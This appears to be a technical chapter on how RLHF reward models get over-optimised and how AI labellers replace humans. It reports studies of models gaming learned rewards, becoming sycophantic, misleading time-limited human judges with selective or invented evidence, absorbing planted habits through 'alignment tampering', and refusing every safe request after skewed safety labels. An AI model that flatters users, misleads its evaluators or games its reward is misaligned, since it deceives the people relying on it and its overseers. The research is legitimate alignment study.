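Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model picks the better of two random answers 75% of the time, about as often as a real one. On average, half the score of the answer it picks is quality and half is error.

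In a variant of this example, one answer in 100 uses a trick, such as a confident but invented citation, that the reward model scores above every ordinary answer. These answers have a true quality of −2. This flaw barely shows in a standard test, because accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75% to 74%.

| n | Score of the pick, noise only | True quality, noise only | Chance that the trick wins | True quality, with the trick |
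|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

With noise alone, the score exaggerates the improvement but quality keeps rising, whereas with the trick, quality peaks at about n = 11 and then collapses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example for reinforcement learning. The worst of three answers gets the highest reward, but the starting model gives that answer only 2% of the time, so the reward correlates with quality until training begins.

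### The scaling curves

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

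Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the price of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the errors take over. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. At twice its peak distance, best-of-n has lost everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it at up to 60,000.

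Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both.

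Simple noise can't explain these curves, because the noise-only columns above show that it never makes quality fall. The proxies must have had something like the trick. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiments show the effect of proxies that fit it poorly, without any flaws in human judgement.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about the rest, so the most a policy can do is find the best of those. The expected best of $N$ draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Separately, a KL budget of $K$ limits the gain to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore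 grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Once the KL budget $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the amount of preference data, further optimisation only exploits errors in the learned reward. Collecting ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then chose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57% for $M$. The evidence for the square root is therefore weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns, although the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The tests selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and used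 no human labels.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in direct preference methods such as DPO, even before training has gone through the data once. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rewards based on written criteria, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%. But an imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

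### When people prefer the wrong answer

More labels help if the reward model fits people's preferences poorly, but not if it fits them well and people prefer the wrong thing. One way to tell these cases apart is to show the trained policy's answers to the original raters. If they dislike answers that the reward model scores highly, the fit is poor. If they like those answers but the answers turn out to be worse on a slower, better-informed check, the problem is the preferences themselves.

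A well-studied example is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with users who are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses 23 features to describe each pair of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data and estimates how each feature affects which answer is chosen. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

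Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how optimising a reward that favours agreement makes a model agree more often. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1/\beta}$. Agreement rises to 40% at $\beta=1$ and to 65% at $\beta=0.5$. It rises much less if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. When scores vary within each group of answers, the difference between the groups' average scores reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only if optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can determine the result.

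Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Correction scored higher on most prompts, but a model trained with PPO still became more sycophantic overall.

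People's preference for agreement may be weaker than this history suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three human preference data sets went along with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of raters and instructions seems to matter a great deal.

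Even a weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Odds of 35.5 to 24.9 correspond to a score difference of 0.35. If a reward model scored every agreeing answer higher by that amount, training a policy with $\beta=0.1$ would raise its agreement rate from 20% to 90%.

#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, so we can't tell from this incident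 how much the ratings contributed on their own.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users liked it in a trial. Those users were giving much the same kind of quick approval that the new reward signal measured, so the trial was poor evidence that the signal was safe to optimise. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. It has since committed to adding tests that do, and to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

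#### More convincing, but no more correct

Approval can also diverge from correctness when people try to judge correctness but lack the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program to judge outputs from before and after training.

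| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. With the second reward, judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

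Part of this result seems to come from faults in the set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main way left to raise the score was to sound persuasive.

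Chandna and colleagues reran the first version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so shortening wasn't the only cause of the original result. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain the other two versions. Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the policy nor the reward model can tell what is right, but weak evidence that RLHF usually does this. That condition is a flaw in a reading test, but it could be normal on problems too hard for both the model and its labellers.

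### When the policy shapes its own labels

The policy can also introduce a flaw into the reward model, because it writes the answers that labellers compare. Suppose the policy's better answers tend to promote a certain brand. Labellers choose those answers for their quality, and the reward model learns to favour the brand as well. This is another case of causal confusion, but here the policy creates the misleading correlation between the brand and quality.

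Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built such a model deliberately. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time and a poor answer that didn't the rest of the time. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair.

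In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The imbalance was similar with human labellers, at 36% and 1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time, so the mention itself doesn't explain the imbalance. The reward model trained on the pairs still preferred the answer that mentioned AI 77% of the time.

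PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-n sampling with n = 16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-n also amplified nine other planted habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and talk of self-preservation. Amplification occurred without the trigger phrase, but not when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

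An unbiased reward model doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred answers without the word when content was similar, but best-of-n still chose more answers with it because those answers were better. The biased labels also had some effect on their own. When Hahm and colleagues used these labels to train two models without the planted link, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

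A model can tamper in this sense without intending to or knowing that it is in training. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary training creates strong links of this kind. But someone with access to the fine-tuning data could plant one.

### Countermeasures

Developers can improve the reward model on the answers the policy is moving towards, or they can limit how far the policy moves.

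Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of collecting fresh labels for a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most variants gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting each time from the original supervised model was safer, because later rounds often failed to repair a policy that had already overoptimised.

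In Hahm and colleagues' study, fresh labels took longer to counter the planted habit of mentioning AI. By the third round, nearly all answers mentioned it, so the new pairs no longer rewarded doing so. The fifth round largely suppressed the habit's spread, but quality also improved more slowly.

The ensembles that Christiano and colleagues used to choose pairs for labelling can also help detect overrated answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose one answer gets five 2s and another gets a 7 and four 1s. The second answer wins on the mean, 2.2 to 2, but loses under the other two rules.

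With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation. With PPO, these rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

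These figures come from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also take extra memory and computation. More importantly, ensembles detect an error only when their members' scores differ, and five reward models trained on the same labels that favour flattery will all score flattery highly. Hahm and colleagues tested a related method that takes less memory and computation because it averages the weights of several reward models into one. Under PPO, every answer still ended up mentioning AI. Two other robust designs limited the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%, but their answers beat the starting model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for weight averaging.

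In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like *early stopping*, which means ending training before quality falls, because the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Early stopping takes little compute, but developers have to know when quality peaks, and the learned reward doesn't show this. They can have people compare saved versions of the policy during training, or set a budget from the amount of data, as Aouad and colleagues suggest. The budget still needs some calibration, since their formula gives its rate of growth but not its exact size.

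Neither a KL limit nor an ensemble changes which answers the labels favour. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that, with the right amount, this keeps sycophancy at the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The method requires a program that recognises false beliefs and agreement with them, including implied agreement. A policy trained against that program can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

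## How a language model takes the human labeller's place

Replacing human raters with an AI labeller changes only the comparison step of the loop. The AI labeller follows written instructions, so a developer can change the standard of judgement by editing a paragraph, whereas human raters would need retraining and would have to relabel the pairs.

### From prompt to training target

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used language models from Google's PaLM 2 family as labellers. Their procedure for labelling two summaries of a Reddit post was as follows.

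1. The prompt opens with instructions. The short version asks which summary is better. The detailed version also defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as instructions for human raters do. A few worked examples can follow.
2. Next come the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
3. In some versions, the prompt then asks for an explanation of which summary is better. The model writes one, and the program adds it to the prompt.
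4. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=". The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescales them to add up to 1.
5. The program repeats the whole query with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the two results.

Suppose summary A comes first, and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24. Dividing 0.56 by their sum, 0.80, gives A a 0.7 chance of being preferred. With B first, the two tokens are equally likely, so A gets 0.5. The average, 0.6, is the soft label used as the reward model's training target. The loss on this pair is lowest when A scores $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher than B.

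The second query is needed because language models often favour an answer for its position. If A had a quality advantage of 0.42 and the answer shown first got an equal bonus, both on the scale of reward scores, the model would produce the 0.7 and the 0.5. Without the bonus it would have given A 0.604, so the average of 0.6 is nearly right. A labeller that always picks the first summary gives A a 1 and then a 0, which average to 0.5. This is a tie, which is much less harmful than a wrong preference. But averaging loses information. A labeller that answers 0.9 and 0.3 produces the same label as one that answers 0.6 both times, although order strongly affects the first labeller and not the second.

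Written reasoning complicates step 4. An explanation usually ends in a verdict, and the model then gives nearly all the probability to the token that repeats it, so the label no longer shows how close the choice was. According to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reading token probabilities was the earlier practice, and model labellers now more commonly explain their reasoning and then name a choice.

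### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to correct the evasiveness that Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from human labels. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels for harm. In place of those labels, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage produces answers to imitate. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer and rewrite it. In its critique, the model points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, and in its revision it advises against hacking. The program does this four times for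 each prompt, drawing a new principle each time. A pretrained model then learns to reproduce the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques seem to have mattered less than the rewriting. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, and the first revision removed most of the harm. When Bai and colleagues asked for revisions without critiques, large models did about as well as before, though small ones did worse. They kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

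In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a *feedback model* chooses between them according to a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, it chooses the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Before relying on such choices, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy rose with model size, and reasoning raised it further for the larger models. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

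AI labels covered only harmlessness. People still supplied every label for helpfulness, and a single reward model learned from both.

| Data | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 182,831 | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a language model |
| Revised answers | 4 per prompt | Language model |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | AI labels |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | Human labels |

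AI supplied 57% of the labels. The model that wrote and criticised the first answers had also learned to be helpful from human labels, so the method still needed human judgement, but less of it.

When the feedback model answered without reasoning, soft labels, which use the model's probabilities directly, gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the model reasoned first, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistants gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this crudely, by limiting every probability to 40–60%. A limit of 20–80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. The limit preserves which response was preferred but removes nearly all information about the strength of the preference. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a score gap of 4.6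 between the two responses, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a gap of only 0.41.

Crowdworkers then talked with 24 versions of the assistants and made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The 52-billion-parameter assistants trained with AI labels were almost never evasive, and at any given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than those trained only on human labels. Having the labelling model reason before it labelled made the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Too much training caused overoptimisation, and some assistants became overly harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts.

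This comparison gives the AI labels an advantage. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the test to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were harmless. The people who had earlier supplied the human harmlessness labels had no such instruction, so the assistant trained on their labels was tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. The two kinds of assistant also started reinforcement learning from different models, since only one had first learned from the revisions. The experiment is good evidence that a page of principles can replace many thousands of human labels for harm, but weak evidence that an AI labeller judges better than people with the same instructions.

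#### The constitution in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of separate principles with a long document that explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including texts that help later models learn it, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings continue the comparisons of 2022, but they are now one of several ways the constitution is used. Anthropic gives no figures for how much each contributes.

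In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. If training enforces the rule even where it doesn't serve the user, the model may learn a more general habit of putting its own protection ahead of the user's needs. Askell and Carlsmith call the document the final authority on how Claude should behave, but acknowledge that training is imprecise and that Claude may not fit the description. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained a base model on documents written by language models, including stories and texts about who Claude is. This method teaches the intended character without preference comparisons.

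### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by having the large PaLM 2 L model relabel pairs that people had already judged. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries (92,000 pairs) and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (over 40,000 pairs each). The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, which is much smaller than the labeller.

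People then ranked answers from the trained policies and the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning, for summaries and helpfulness. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful.

| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, wins over the baseline | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpfulness, wins over the baseline | 63% | 64% |
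| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

In direct comparisons, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. For both kinds of label, over half of the apparent gain on summaries came from writing longer ones. The 12-point lead on harmlessness was statistically significant, but a flat refusal scores full marks on that measure, so the lead doesn't show whether the policy avoided the evasiveness that Bai and colleagues were trying to remove.

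The near-tie is surprising because the AI labels produced less accurate reward models. For summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices correctly 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. Part of this gap is expected because the test labels came from the same kind of rater as the human training labels. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning those raters' habits, which doesn't necessarily help the policy when other people judge it.

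Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on the human and AI summary labels together. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test, so the extra labels didn't help. Neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved results on a fourth data set, the Stanford Human Preferences, after correction for length. The evidence that the two kinds of label are equivalent therefore comes from three tasks on which human labels were known to work.

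#### Prompts and labeller size

Lee and colleagues chose a prompt by measuring how often the language model's choice matched the human's. They counted a soft label of 0.6 for A as a choice of A, and used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
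| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task improved on the short instructions by less than 3 points. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 points, so many of the differences are too small to interpret. Examples helped only with harmlessness, and adding eight of them to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations also lowered agreement on summaries, from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five explanations, so whether averaging helps may depend on the model and the questions.

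Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues estimated for the summary data. The comparison favours the labeller because, for summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human rater expressed high confidence, which are presumably easier. They report no such filter for the other two tasks, where agreement was 6 to 9 points lower even with the best prompts.

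The size of the labeller mattered much more than the wording of the prompt. The last column gives the share of summary pairs for which the labeller chose the same position after the summaries were swapped.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen twice |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

When the large model (L) was inconsistent, it nearly always picked the summary shown first, while the two smaller models (S and XS) nearly always picked the second. Position bias could explain much of the small model's lower agreement. If the averaged label is no better than chance on the inconsistent pairs, agreement on the remaining pairs is about 84% for L, 80% for S and 79% for XS. Those pairs are probably easier, especially for XS, so this calculation overstates its accuracy. But it suggests that XS often picks by position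 and is reasonably accurate when it doesn't.

#### A labeller no stronger than the policy

A small labeller was enough to train a better policy. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries, the XS policy trained on those labels beat the baseline 68% of the time. With the large labeller, the policy won 71% of the time, but the difference isn't statistically significant. After correction for length, both win rates were 59%.

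Yet another experiment in the same paper seems to show that small differences in agreement matter. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, one with a short prompt (76.1% agreement) and one with a detailed prompt and reasoning (78.0%). People preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. However, the reward model for the short prompt was more accurate, at 77.9% compared with 74.2% for the detailed one.

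These results suggest that agreement alone doesn't determine the quality of the policy. Labels with 62.7% agreement led to a 68% win rate over the baseline, while labels with 76.1% agreement led to only 63%. Some of this difference is noise, since labels from the detailed prompt gave 67% in one test and 71% in another. The kind of error probably matters too, but an agreement rate counts random and systematic mistakes equally.

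Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model, which they call *direct RLAIF*. During reinforcement learning, the labeller reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The program reads the probability $P(i)$ of each rating and computes the average,

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

which it then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. If the labeller gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, then $s=7.1$, and a linear rescaling gives a reward of 0.36. The average can distinguish two answers whose most likely rating is 7 in both cases.

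With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, a policy trained by direct scoring beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model built from the same judge's comparisons. When people compared the two policies head to head, they preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't become outdated as the policy changes. However, direct scoring requires a call to the judge for every answer during training. Later systems with judges of this kind differ mainly in what the judge checks.

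Direct scoring beat the baseline on helpfulness 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model. A model can therefore provide a useful training signal for itself, at least for one round on this task. Lee and colleagues didn't test direct scoring on harmlessness.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label costs about a tenth as much as a human one. Each AI label takes two queries of 830 tokens, each with a 61-token explanation, which together cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 price. A commercial labelling service charged about 67 cents for a person to read 304 words and choose the better summary. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and of setting up either system. Lambert's figures for 2026 are a dollar or more for a human label and under a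 cent for an AI one.

### Should the stronger model label answers or write them?

A strong language model that can compare a weaker model's answers could also write answers for the weaker model to imitate. People find it much harder to write a good answer than to recognise one, but for a language model, comparing can even take more compute than writing, because it has to read two answers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked which use of the strong model works better.

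Popular training recipes may make AI labels look more valuable than they are. In these recipes, a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then trains on labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage might help simply because it is the first time the model learns from GPT-4.

To test this, Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude write new answers. They then trained several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. One version of each model learned to imitate answers to all the prompts. Another learned to imitate answers to 10% of them and was then trained with DPO on AI-labelled pairs for the other 90%.

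| Answers to imitate | AI labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Starting point for comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Win rate usually over 10 points higher |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as the row above, or better |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no further gain |

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. The win rates came from 805 instructions on which GPT-4 or Claude compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The labeller and the test judge were the same model with the same prompt, so DPO was training for almost exactly what the test measured. Imitation did as well or better without that advantage, which makes the result stronger than it first looks.

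Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem that has 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality, and the weak model's on the 40th. Training the weak model on labels for 500,000 pairs of its own answers improves it, but not to the strong model's level. However good its judgement, a labeller can only choose among the answers it sees, and hardly any of these are as good as the strong model's. Training the weak model to imitate 500,000 of the strong model's answers works better.

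That fits the case in which the model first imitates GPT-3.5, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4's labels added so little when the model had first imitated GPT-4. In the main experiments, each pair contained one answer from the model that had written the fine-tuning data and one from the model in training, so the pairs did contain excellent answers when GPT-4 had written the data. A likely explanation is that GPT-4's answer nearly always won, in which case the labels mostly trained the model to write like GPT-4, which it had already learned to do by imitation.

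The model being trained also mattered. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's labels, while Mistral 7B gained a lot. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' labelled pairs, Llama's win rate went from 45.0% to 47.6% and Mistral's from 71.1% to 68.5%. The difference therefore came much more from the models than from the pairs.

GPT-4 judged the answers instead of people, and it may favour a model that has learned to write like GPT-4. The experiments also used only one round of offline DPO. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to replacing people with AI models in the standard procedure, and they expect labels to help more when the pairs include better answers.

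#### How far the two results conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons, so both results can be true. Lee and colleagues found AI labels about as useful as human labels, while Sharma and colleagues found AI-written answers at least as useful as AI labels.

Lee and colleagues' results on summaries fit Sharma and colleagues' explanation. The baseline had learned from Reddit users' summaries, which were poor. People preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 79% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found that labels help when the model has imitated weak answers and a better judge supplies the labels. This may hold even for the small labeller, since a model doesn't need to be large to recognise a better summary than a Reddit user's.

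Sharma and colleagues' abstract claims that the gains come almost entirely from using a labeller stronger than the writer of the fine-tuning data. The helpfulness test with direct scoring conflicts with this claim, because the policy beat its starting point 66% of the time without any stronger model. That is one result on one task, without a correction for length, but Constitutional AI also provides evidence against the claim. Its feedback models came from the same series as the assistants they helped to train, and the AI labels still reduced harm beyond what imitating the revisions had achieved.

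Neither paper runs the most direct comparison of the two uses of a strong model. That experiment would train one copy of PaLM 2 XS to imitate answers written by PaLM 2 L, train a second copy on L's labels, and ask people which copy gives better answers.

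## Judges that score answers during training

In direct RLAIF, a language model scores each of the policy's answers during training, without a separate reward model. Developers who train on AI judgements can use this method, or they can collect labels once and fit a fixed reward model to them.

A fixed reward model takes much less computation to use than a judge that scores answers during training. Lee and colleagues needed 184,000 queries to label 92,000 pairs of summaries, and after that a small network could score any answer in a single pass. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the judge throughout training to score 16 answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, which takes 320,000 queries for every pass through the prompts. Checking 7 to 20 criteria in separate queries would take between 2.2 and 6.4 million. Written reasoning adds more computation, because the judge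 has to generate it token by token. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by running the judge only between rounds of training.

With the extra queries, the reward no longer depends on a sample of old answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small gap in such a sample can make a policy refuse safe requests. The team, at OpenAI, added human safety labels to a reward model's training data, making up about 1% of the comparisons. The policy trained with that reward model refused every safe request in their test set. Only a third of the labelled safe requests had included a refusal for labellers to mark down, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Adding bad refusals to the data fixed the problem. A live judge with the right instructions would have penalised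 needless refusals as soon as the policy produced them.

A live judge also makes systematic errors. A reward model fitted to its labels learns those errors and adds its own, so using the judge directly removes only the errors that the reward model adds. The judge's instructions can also go out of date if the policy learns to give a kind of bad answer that they don't mention.

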